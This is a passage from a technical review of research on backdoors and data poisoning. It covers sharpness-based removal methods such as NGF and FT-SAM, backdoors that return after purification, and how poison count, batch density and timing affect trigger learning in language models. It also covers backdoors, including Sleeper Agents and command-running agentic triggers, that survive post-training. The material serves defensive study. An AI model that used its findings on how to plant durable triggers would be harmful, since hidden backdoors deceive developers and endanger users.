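The other measure is the worst rise in the loss within a small distance ρ of the weights w:

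max L(w + d) − L(w), with ‖d‖ ≤ ρ

At a minimum of the loss, this rise is about ½λ_max ρ² when ρ is small, so the two measures agree. They can differ when ρ is large, because the curvature changes with distance from the minimum.

A model with a single weight shows how curvature limits the learning rate. Suppose the loss is ½aw², where a is the curvature. The gradient is aw, so one step of gradient descent at learning rate η gives

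w ← (1 − ηa) w

The weight w approaches the minimum only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature a must be below 2/η. At a learning rate η of 0.1, the limit is 20. With a curvature of 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so the weight crosses the minimum but ends up closer to it. With a curvature of 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so the weight moves further away.

A deep network trained in batches follows this rule only roughly, but it explains why high learning rates tend to lead to flatter minima. The limit applies to the loss on the training data, which includes any poisoned examples.

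### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret and colleagues introduced *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM) in 2020 to improve accuracy on new data. SAM minimizes the worst loss near the weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves:

minimize over w: max L(w + d), with ‖d‖ ≤ ρ

Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so SAM approximates it with one move uphill. Each training step has two parts:

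1. d = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖
2. w ← w − η ∇L(w + d)

SAM first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then uses that gradient to update the original weights. In the one-weight example, the gradient grows from aw to a(w + ρ) when w is positive. The increase, aρ, is proportional to the curvature. Each step needs two gradient computations instead of one, which slows training.

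### Are backdoored models sharper?

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) propose in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* that a backdoored model reaches a sharper minimum because it has to fit both clean and poisoned data. They call this a conjecture and support it with measurements, not a proof.

They trained a PreActResNet18, a variant of ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, and computed λ_max and the trace on clean training images. λ_max was 20.1 for a clean model, 574 for BadNets (a patch), 716 for Blend (a picture blended over the whole image), 616 for a Trojan attack, and 564 for Dynamic, which generates a different trigger for each image. All four attacks use false labels and had a success rate of 100%.

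A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the backdoor need not be the cause. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its outputs. For example, suppose a network with two weights, a and b, outputs abx and has the loss ½(ab − 1)². Every pair of weights with ab = 1 is a minimum and computes the same function. There, λ_max equals a² + b², which is 2 when a = b = 1 but about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.1.

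Normalization layers cause the same problem, since halving every weight in a scale-invariant set quadruples the curvature in those weights. Two training runs that end with different weight norms can therefore differ in λ_max for reasons unrelated to triggers.

Sharpness also depends on how confident the predictions are. In logistic regression, the curvature is proportional to q(1 − q), the same factor that appears in the dropout penalty, so it shrinks as confidence grows. Suppose a network's logit for the correct class is 3 higher than the logit for its rival. Tripling the final layer's weights raises the difference to 9 and reduces the main part of the curvature in the earlier layers about fortyfold, but it changes no predicted class, so clean accuracy and attack success stay the same.

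Thousands of false labels could lower a network's confidence on clean images even without a trigger. The clean CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 95.21%, while the four backdoored models had accuracies between 89.57% and 94.11%. Karim and colleagues compare only clean and backdoored models. Two control experiments would help separate the effects of the false labels from those of the trigger, one with the same false labels and no trigger, and one with the trigger added to correctly labeled images of every class.

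The earlier ridge example also gives little reason to expect a sharp minimum. Its curvature in the trigger's weight is 2pτ², which is tiny when the poisoning rate p is low. On clean images, the curvature is zero because they never contain the trigger. Any extra sharpness on clean data must therefore come from a deep network sharing weights between the trigger and ordinary features, or from the damage the poison does.

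Timing weakens the link further. In these experiments, the gap in sharpness became clear only late in training, as clean accuracy and attack success approached their final values. In the *Anti-Backdoor Learning* experiments, the loss on most kinds of poisoned data was almost zero after two epochs. Much of the sharpness may therefore develop after a network has learned the trigger.

### Removal with the natural gradient

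Karim and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by moving the model to a flatter minimum. Their method, natural gradient fine-tuning (NGF), retrains only the final classification layer on a small clean sample, which for CIFAR-10 was 1% of the training set, or 500 images. Each step is

w ← w − η F⁻¹ ∇L(w)

F is the *Fisher information matrix*, estimated by multiplying each example's gradient by its transpose and averaging over the examples. Dividing by F makes the steps larger in directions where the clean examples have small gradients. Inverting F for a whole network would be impractical, but the final layer has only 5,120 weights.

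Large steps could also damage the main task, so the method penalizes moving each weight from its starting value. The penalty is proportional to how strongly the model's performance on clean images depends on that weight.

The table compares NGF with ordinary fine-tuning by SGD, after 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01:

| Treatment | BadNets λ_max | BadNets attack success | BadNets clean accuracy | Blend λ_max | Blend attack success | Blend clean accuracy |
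|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 573.8 | 100% | 92.96% | 715.5 | 100% | 94.11% |
| SGD, all layers | 4.42 | 4.87% | 85.92% | 4.65 | 4.77% | 87.61% |
| SGD, final layer | 556.1 | 98.27% | 90.17% | 541.7 | 97.29% | 93.48% |
| NGF, final layer | 2.79 | 1.86% | 88.32% | 2.43 | 0.38% | 91.17% |

Across 13 attacks on CIFAR-10, NGF lowered attack success by an average of 95 percentage points and clean accuracy by 3.3. Fine-tuning all layers with SGD lowered attack success by 92.6 points and clean accuracy by 6.0. On ImageNet, NGF lowered attack success by 94 points and clean accuracy by 3.9. NGF did worst against a composite attack on CIFAR-10, which still succeeded 24.6% of the time.

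The choice of optimizer made a large difference when only the final layer could change. Against BadNets, attack success was still 98% after fine-tuning with Adam and 91% with SAM. Karim and colleagues attribute such failures to these optimizers rarely escaping bad local minima. That can't be literally true for the final layer, because when the rest of the network is fixed, the usual classification loss is convex in the final layer's weights and has no bad local minima.

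Slow progress is a better explanation, because a backdoored model already classifies clean images well and they therefore produce small gradients. Training the final layer with SGD for 2,500 epochs instead of 100 reduced the Blend attack's success rate to 7.13%, with a clean accuracy of 92.46%, higher than with NGF. The BadNets attack still succeeded 82.34% of the time after the longer training.

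The natural gradient speeds up this process. Suppose every clean example has the same gradient g on a single weight. Then F is g², and the step is η/g, so a smaller gradient leads to a larger step. NGF may work because it moves the weights a long way when ordinary fine-tuning would barely move them, and the drop in λ_max may be a by-product. The purified BadNets model had a λ_max of 2.79, compared with 20.1 for the clean model, but it was less accurate. If λ_max measured only the presence of a backdoor, removing the backdoor should have brought it back to about 20.

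### Removal with SAM

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, studied why plain fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place. (This is not the group behind the moderate-fitting study.) They fine-tuned a PreActResNet18 containing a Blended backdoor, poisoned at a rate of 10%, for 100 epochs on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all clean. The attack success rate fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%.

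They then measured how much the output of each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer changed when the trigger appeared (*trigger-activated change*, or TAC). Neurons with a high TAC also tended to have large weights. Fine-tuning hardly changed the size of any neuron's weights. The gradients on the clean images were small and about the same size for trigger-related neurons as for the others, so fine-tuning had no particular effect on the trigger-related neurons.

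Their method, FT-SAM, uses SAM for the fine-tuning. It also lets large weights move further than small ones in the uphill step:

d = ρ T²∇L(w) / ‖T∇L(w)‖

T is a diagonal matrix containing the absolute value of each weight. The loss on clean images is higher at the shifted weights w + d, so the gradient there is no longer close to zero. The neurons with the largest weights are disturbed the most, and their weights shrink the most during training.

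Scaling the uphill step in this way also avoids the problem raised by Dinh and colleagues. In the two-weight example, changing a and b by fixed percentages changes their product by the same amount whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. Unlike λ_max, FT-SAM's form of sharpness therefore does not depend on that kind of rescaling. Rescaling still changes the size of a neuron's weights, so the correlation between that size and TAC is weaker evidence about how the method works.

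The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images available for fine-tuning. LF adds a smooth pattern to the whole image, and SSBA adds a different faint pattern to each image.

| Attack | Attack success before | After plain fine-tuning | After FT-SAM | Clean accuracy before | After plain fine-tuning | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.79% | 1.70% | 1.63% | 91.82% | 90.29% | 92.21% |
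| Blended | 97.71% | 82.22% | 4.91% | 93.44% | 92.48% | 92.44% |
| LF | 99.06% | 93.89% | 3.81% | 93.01% | 92.37% | 91.07% |
| SSBA | 97.07% | 90.04% | 2.80% | 92.88% | 92.47% | 92.12% |
| Clean-label | 99.93% | 10.76% | 3.52% | 84.55% | 90.38% | 90.72% |
| Average of ten attacks | 95.71% | 38.81% | 2.47% | 91.24% | 91.83% | 92.10% |

Average clean accuracy rose because two clean-label attacks had badly damaged the original models, and fine-tuning repaired them. For the other eight attacks, FT-SAM lowered clean accuracy by about half a point. The drop was larger on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. There, FT-SAM reduced average attack success from 89.64% to 1.16% and clean accuracy from 56.35% to 52.18%. Plain fine-tuning left attack success at 41.76% and clean accuracy at 55.75%.

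### Why plain fine-tuning gives conflicting results

Plain fine-tuning of the whole network removed the Blend backdoor for Karim's group but left it almost intact for Zhu's, although the two experiments look very similar. Both used a PreActResNet18, CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 10%, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 epochs. When both groups used 1% of the images for fine-tuning, attack success was 4.77% for Karim's group and 87.98% for Zhu's.

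Fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 points in Karim's experiment and by 1.4 in Zhu's, which suggests that the weights moved much further in Karim's. The stability limit may explain why. At a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent is stable up to a curvature of 200, or about 380 with a momentum of 0.9. Karim's backdoored models had a λ_max of at least 564, so fine-tuning all the layers at that rate could have pushed them out of their minima. Training only the final layer excludes the curvature of the other layers, which would explain why it stayed stable and kept the backdoor.

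This explanation is an inference, since neither group tested it and Zhu's group did not report λ_max. It suggests that the learning rate can determine whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) also reports that plain fine-tuning removes backdoors when a trainer adapts a pretrained model or encoder to a new task. For a model that already does its final task, the paper recommends a modified procedure, super-fine-tuning.

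Results for plain fine-tuning can also vary erratically within one study. In Zhu's experiments on the Trojan attack, attack success after fine-tuning was 99.70% with 1% of the images, 35.50% with 5% and 99.61% with 10%. More clean data should not make the backdoor harder to remove, so a single figure for plain fine-tuning is a poor baseline.

### SAM can strengthen a backdoor during poisoned training

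Training a flat model from the start does not necessarily prevent a backdoor, even though flattening a model can remove one. Removal uses only clean data, so SAM favors weights at which small changes do little harm on clean images, and nothing in the data rewards a response to the trigger. During poisoned training, the loss also includes the poisoned examples, so SAM can reach a flat minimum where the network keeps giving the attacker's label even when the weights change slightly.

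The ridge example shows the effect in a small model. Suppose the model has already learned the clean features and there is no penalty on the weights. SAM's uphill step then makes the error on triggered examples larger, which strengthens the gradient that corrects it. The weight on the trigger grows faster than under ordinary gradient descent by a factor of

1 + ρτ / gap

where τ is the trigger's size and the gap is the remaining distance between the model's output and the attacker's label. With ρ = 0.1, a 3-by-3 patch (τ = 3) and a gap of 2, the trigger is learned 15% faster. The poisoning rate cancels because SAM always moves the full distance ρ, however weak the gradient. SAM speeds up clean features too, but nothing in this model makes it slow down the trigger.

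Two members of the FT-SAM team, Mingli Zhu and Baoyuan Wu, later tested SAM on poisoned data. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used SAM to try to make the backdoor stronger, because many methods for finding poisoned examples fail when the backdoor is weak. Across several attacks and poisoning rates on CIFAR-10, the TAC of the most affected neurons had a correlation of 0.71 with detection quality.

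Training with SAM increased the TAC of the neurons that already responded most to the trigger and reduced it for some of the others. The weights of the trigger-related neurons also grew, whereas they shrink in FT-SAM. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the poisoned examples in training. They also prove that, in a two-layer network, neurons that push the output strongly towards the attacker's label get a larger increase in input from a SAM update on a poisoned example than from an SGD update.

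The poisoned examples also became easier to find. One detection method, Spectral Signature, found 32.9% of the examples poisoned by the Blended attack when the model was trained normally and 90.6% when it was trained with SAM. Its false alarms fell from 4.4% to 0.3% of the clean examples. For BadNets, the share found rose from 70.8% to 86.0%. The full method also rescales the network's features before detection, and it raised the share found by an average of 34 percentage points over all the attacks and detectors.

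TAC depends on the scale of a neuron's output, so a rise in TAC alone would be weak evidence. But TAC fell for other neurons and detection improved, which a change of scale alone is unlikely to explain. These experiments don't measure how much poisoned data an attacker needs. The main tests used a poisoning rate of 5%, at which most of these attacks already succeed with ordinary training.

A low poisoning rate would be more informative. At 0.1%, the attacks succeeded only 31.8% of the time on average, so SAM could raise or lower that figure. Comparing attack success under SAM and SGD at that rate, with equal clean accuracy, would show whether SAM moves the resistance point. Existing evidence doesn't support relying on SAM to keep a model from learning a trigger, and there is some reason to expect SAM to help the model learn it. SAM can still be useful on poisoned data if the trainer uses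 the resulting model only to find the poison and then discards the model.

### Does the removal last?

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 removal methods, not including NGF, against eight attacks on three data sets and four network architectures. Only FT-SAM and one other method beat plain fine-tuning at both reducing attack success and getting triggered images classified correctly afterwards. The improvement came with a larger and more variable loss of clean accuracy, especially when the trainer had only two or ten clean images per class. FT-SAM's effect on attack success also varied with the poisoning rate, which a trainer usually doesn't know.

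These tests measured each model immediately after removal. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, trained the purified models further on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. They used less than 1% of the original number of poisoned images, which is fewer than 25 for CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%.

After five epochs of further training, the backdoor returned in models purified by every practical method tested, including FT-SAM. Attack success recovered by an average of about 82% for one leading method that prunes neurons and 85% for another that resets and retrains the final layer. Clean models given the same training did not learn the trigger to a comparable degree. A purified model can therefore be much less resistant to relearning a backdoor than a model that never had it is to learning it.

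Min and colleagues attribute this weakness to removal changing the model too little. They moved in a straight line from the purified weights to the backdoored ones and found that the purified models were still too close to the backdoored model. Fine-tuning on images with the real trigger and their correct labels did move the weights far enough, and attack success stayed low after the further training. A trainer who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, so they propose a method that reconstructs a likely trigger and then pushes the weights further from the backdoored model. This method also kept attack success low in the same test.

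An attacker may not need to retrain the model. The same study trained a generator to make small image changes that imitate the effect of the further training, shifting each pixel by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels. Adding these changes to triggered images brought back the backdoor in purified models without changing their weights.

Neither evaluation tested whether a backdoor removed by FT-SAM would return if training continued on clean data alone. The next section covers how backdoors fade during ordinary clean training. The risk is greater for a trainer who purifies a model and then keeps updating it with data from the same untrusted source, because a few dozen new poisoned images may be enough to restore the backdoor.

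## When poisoned examples appear and how they are grouped

A few new poisoned images can restore a backdoor after it has been removed, so the timing of the poison matters as well as the amount. Two quantities describe the poisoning besides the poison count and the poisoning rate: position, the stage of training at which the poisoned examples appear, and *per-batch poison density*, their share of a batch.

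The poisoning rate, the number of poisoned examples, their density within a batch and their timing can all vary separately. With the 75 patched CIFAR-10 images, adding 50,000 clean images halves the poisoning rate but leaves the count at 75. If the trainer shuffles the data into batches of 50, a poisoned batch usually contains one patched image, a density of 2%. If the trainer instead reads the files in the order they arrived, all 75 might fall in two neighbouring batches at the start or end of an epoch.

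The position of poisoned examples in the training order matters less for image classifiers, which usually train on every image many times. Large language models train on most of their text only once, during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which they learn to predict the next word.

### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data determines if a language model learns a trigger. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6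 billion to 260 billion tokens.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents teach a model to write gibberish after the trigger, which researchers call a *denial-of-service* attack. Souly and her co-authors scattered 100, 250 or 500 of them at random through the training text and trained three models for each combination of settings, 72 in total.

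The measure of success was the increase in *perplexity* after the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant the output had clearly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many documents the attacker would need if every model required the rate that worked on the smallest one.

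| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the tokens | Documents needed at the smallest model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it learned the trigger from the same 250 poisoned documents. This suggests that a large amount of clean text does not prevent a model from learning a backdoor from a few hundred poisoned documents. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, especially with 500 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger training set gives attackers more places to plant the same number of documents.

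One limit of the design is that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset some of the dilution. The runs on half and double the usual data avoid this problem, but they vary the amount of clean text only fourfold at each model size. The experimenters also tried only three poison counts, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 documents and could differ between model sizes by a factor of up to 2.5.

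### Why clean data may not dilute a trigger

The ridge example suggests why the count could matter more than the rate. Without a penalty, the share of the backdoor that the model learns in t steps was 1 − e^(−2ηts), where η is the learning rate and s = pτ² is the trigger's strength. If each batch has b examples, the model sees n = tpb poisoned examples in those steps. Substituting this gives

share learned = 1 − e^(−2ητ²n/b)

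The poisoning rate p no longer appears. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so in this model they lengthen the run without changing the trigger's weight. This result assumes no penalty and no weights shared between the trigger and the clean task, so it explains why dilution can fail but doesn't prove that it always does.

Fine-tuning shows the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and attack success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to the results, which puts the number needed for 50% success at about 17 with the least clean data and 20 with the most. Other formulas would fit similarly well, so these figures are approximate.

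*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open language model. The backdoor makes a model that runs computer commands also upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. No run with fewer than about 750 poisoned examples reached 90% attack success, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

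The number of poisoned documents needed depends on the behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make models run an attacker's script. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then trained the models further on clean data to carry out tasks on a command line. With 250 poisoned documents, attack success after this training was 0% in all five runs, across three model sizes. Souly's group tested a much simpler behaviour, writing gibberish, and measured it straight after pretraining.

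Hu's results also show that the number of poisoned documents alone doesn't determine the outcome. The next table shows three runs with the same number of poisoned documents and a trigger made of rare characters. An attack counts as successful on a prompt if the model produces the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | Attack success after all training |
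|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Each row is a single run, and repeated runs in the same study varied widely. At a rate of 0.1%, three runs of the largest model had attack success rates between 3.8% and 20.0%. The table therefore can't show whether the additional clean text protected the 4-billion-parameter model, but its results are a reason not to assume that the count applies universally.

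The poisoning rate does affect a model's overall quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of the share of poisoned tokens. Adding clean text may therefore protect overall quality without stopping the model from learning a trigger, though the paper doesn't measure backdoors.

### When clean data strengthens the trigger

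Adding clean data can help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, but no clean images of 0 to 4. On new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, adding the patch made the network classify them as "7" only 9.8% of the time. After they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data, that rate rose to 60.5%.

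Without the clean images, the network has two ways to explain the label "7": the patch, or the shapes of the digits 0 to 4. The added images rule out the shapes and leave the patch. Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression. Suppose N poisoned examples share a general feature of size 3, such as the shape of a digit, and a trigger of size 1. B clean examples have the same general feature but no trigger, and their correct output is 0 instead of 1. If A is the output that the general feature produces and V is the output that the trigger produces, the model minimizes

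N(1 − A − V)² + BA² + λ(A²/9 + V²)

As in the earlier ridge example, the larger feature gets the smaller penalty. With N = 100 and λ = 10, the trigger's share of the attacker's target output is:

| Clean examples B | Output from the trigger alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 90% |

This doesn't contradict the CutMix results, where images without the patch weakened the trigger. That attack was clean-label, so the patch-free birds were still labeled "bird" and gave the network another way to predict the attacker's class. Here the patch-free digits have different labels from the patched ones, so the patch is the only reliable way to predict that class.

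Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in language models. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B to always answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, it answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never for the control prompts. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the longer run wasn't the cause.

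In a typical attack, the training data already contains many clean examples that resemble the poison, so adding more would probably change little. Adding clean examples matters most when all the poison comes in one file with its own format. A trainer could test such a file by training on it alone, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing it with clean data.

Clean data also kept the SilentCall backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful runs produced the malicious command on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did.

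### Crowded batches need more poison

Souly and colleagues studied the grouping of poisoned examples using Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point, after 71,000 batches of 1,024 text sequences. The trigger was three invented Latin-sounding words that made the model switch from English to German.

The trigger appeared in 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences in each poisoned batch. These batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. Over 100 steps, the heaviest mixture contained about 51,000 poisoned sequences and the lightest about 2,000.

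At a fixed density, the gaps between poisoned batches made little difference. The model needed about the same number of poisoned sequences whether they arrived at every step or at every fifth. Denser batches required slightly fewer steps but more poison in total. For example, if a model learned the trigger in ten steps at a density of 10% and in eight steps at 50%, it would need about 1,000 poisoned sequences in the first case and 4,100 in the second. (The step counts are invented.)

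Souly and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. The ridge example doesn't predict this, because under ordinary gradient descent a batch with five times as much poison moves the trigger's weight about five times as far. Adam could account for the difference because it rescales gradients, so extra copies of the trigger in one batch enlarge the gradient without enlarging the step in proportion. Clipping the gradient of a whole batch would have a similar effect. Repeating the experiment with plain SGD and no clipping would show whether either explanation is right.

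Real attacks are unlikely to produce such dense batches by chance. At Pythia's batch size, 260 billion tokens make about 124,000 batches, so 250 documents scattered among them would rarely fall in the same batch. Density matters more when a trainer keeps data from one source together or fine-tunes on a small data set. In those cases, shuffling could make the attacker's examples more effective by spreading them over more steps.

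### Early and late poison in pretraining

Clean training before poisoning might also make a model harder to change. Souly and colleagues tested this by starting from Pythia checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, out of about 143,000 in the full run. They then trained each model on up to ten batches in which every sequence was poisoned.

The first test used the same low learning rate at all three points in Pythia's training, so that only the amount of earlier clean training differed. Attack success was high after about four batches every time. The second test used the learning rate that Pythia's developers had used at each point. Attack success was again high after about four batches, although the results at the 35,000-batch point, where the learning rate was higher, were noisier.

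The latest checkpoint had seen four times as much clean text as the earliest but was not visibly more resistant to poisoning. However, the test is coarse. Four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned sequences and no clean ones, so the test can't detect a difference of a few hundred sequences, which is more than the 250 documents that sufficed in the main experiment.

Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly corrected these mistakes, while the real trigger continued to work. This gives early poisoning one advantage for the attacker, since the backdoor can be more precise and harder to find by accident than one from the last few batches.

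### First, last or shuffled in fine-tuning

The position of the poisoned examples had a larger effect when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama. They compared shuffling them with placing them all at the beginning or all at the end, using 1,000 or 10,000 examples in total. The poisoned examples always came with an equal number of harmful requests that the model should refuse. Each result was the median of five runs.

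Poisoned examples were most effective when shuffled into the rest of the training data. At a constant learning rate, placing them at the end also worked well when there were at least 100, but 20 were too few. The results for early poison are less clear because 20 examples at the beginning were enough according to the text, but early poison is described as mostly ineffective in a figure caption in the same appendix.

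If the text is right, fine-tuning on harmless examples first makes a small amount of later poison harder to learn, even though the same fine-tuning doesn't fully erase an existing backdoor. Souly and colleagues found some support for this: the model needed fewer poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when they came after 1,000 harmless examples than when they came after 10,000. They have no good explanation for this difference. The pretraining checkpoints showed no such effect, possibly because those experiments used so much poison.

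Late poison became ineffective when the learning rate fell steadily to zero over the run. If 100 poisoned examples and their 100 matching refusals make up the last 2% of the data, the average learning rate over them is 1% of its starting value, compared with 50% for shuffled poison. In the ridge formula, the effect of a small amount of poison is proportional to the learning rate, so the late examples would have about a fiftieth of the effect of shuffled ones. Early poison was also mostly ineffective. It gets a high learning rate under this schedule, but its effect has to last through all the clean training that follows.

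A lower learning rate also increased the number of poisoned examples needed when the data was shuffled. In tests on GPT-3.5-Turbo, reducing the rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The ridge formula predicts a sixteenfold increase, so it greatly overestimates the protection here. These runs used a single pass over 1,000 examples, so the lower rate also meant less training overall.

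### Order can matter without any poison

Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, changed only the order in which a model saw its training data. This lowered test accuracy by anywhere from less than 2 to about 80 percentage points, depending on the order, the task and the batch size. The same examples in a different order can produce a different model because each training step starts from the weights that the previous steps produced.

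Later results suggest that a limited change of order does less harm. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) describes an attack that chooses which examples come first and does not change the rest. The attack lowered accuracy modestly, and the model continued to learn.

Both attacks require control over the order of training, which someone who only posts documents on the web doesn't have. Shuffling the data on a trusted machine removes that control, but the model can still learn triggers already in the data.

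### How quickly a backdoor fades

Training on clean data after the poisoned examples can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained the last Pythia checkpoint on five poisoned batches, then on clean text for most of the remaining 1,000 steps. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took longer. The backdoor still partly worked after this clean training, although only five of the run's 143,000 batches were poisoned.

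Souly and colleagues also compared three combinations of density and spacing, and attack success began close to 100% in all three. The backdoors then faded at different speeds over at least 1,700 clean steps. One fell faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so their ranking depended on when they were measured. They draw no conclusion about which combination makes a backdoor last longest because they had only three cases.

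Weight decay is probably too slow to explain this fading. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay strength of 0.1, it would take about 69,000 steps to halve a weight that receives no other updates. The clean text must therefore be changing weights that the backdoor also uses. The simplest ridge model predicts no forgetting because it leaves out this sharing.

When Llama was fine-tuned on poisoned examples first, attack success fell to nearly zero after 100,000 harmless examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. That is a lot of extra training, given that the model can learn the trigger from a few dozen examples.

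### Surviving post-training

Before releasing a language model, developers usually train it further to make it helpful and safe. This *post-training* often starts with supervised fine-tuning on good answers and continues with direct preference optimization, which teaches the model to prefer the better of two answers. Whether a backdoor survives seems to depend on how directly this training counteracts it.

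Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that used SAM to detect poison, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a denial-of-service backdoor survived both stages and produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. It also survived at 0.001%, or about 1 million tokens, a little over twice the amount in Souly's 250 documents. A backdoor that made the model repeat its private instructions survived at 0.1%, but one that made it comply with harmful requests did not.

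Safety training opposes the harmful-request backdoor most directly, because it teaches the model to refuse similar requests. Ordinary post-training does little to discourage a gibberish response to a string that never appears in its data. Such direct opposition would also explain why Souly and colleagues could largely remove their German backdoor. They fine-tuned Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which trains against writing German, and attack success fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 100 such examples reduced attack success to below 30%. Typical post-training would not target an unknown backdoor so precisely.

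*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) reached a more pessimistic result. According to Souly and colleagues, it found that backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. The backdoors were created after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues point out that this differs from an attack in which someone controls only a small part of the pretraining text. The papers therefore disagree about whether backdoors survive partly because they differ in the amount and timing of poisoned data, as well as in model size and later training.

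Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining text, and the backdoor remained strong through later training. In their main experiment, they poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, and the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". With 32 attempts allowed per prompt, attack success for the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference optimization and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. With a single attempt, the final rate was 50.9%.

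Two attacks with the same number, rate and position of poisoned examples can differ greatly in how well they survive later training, depending on how the poison is written. The successful documents described the trigger and its command as a fact, for example in a note about a software update. When the poison consisted of sample conversations instead, final attack success was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training replaces a learned pattern of conversation more easily than a belief about which command is appropriate.

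Evidence on model size also conflicts. In Hu's experiment, final attack success under the same conditions rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after supervised fine-tuning, about 40% at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 1.3 billion. That experiment used no trigger and measured a general preference for one entity, such as a product, over another. Such a preference affects many ordinary answers, so post-training has more opportunities to change it than a response to a rare trigger.

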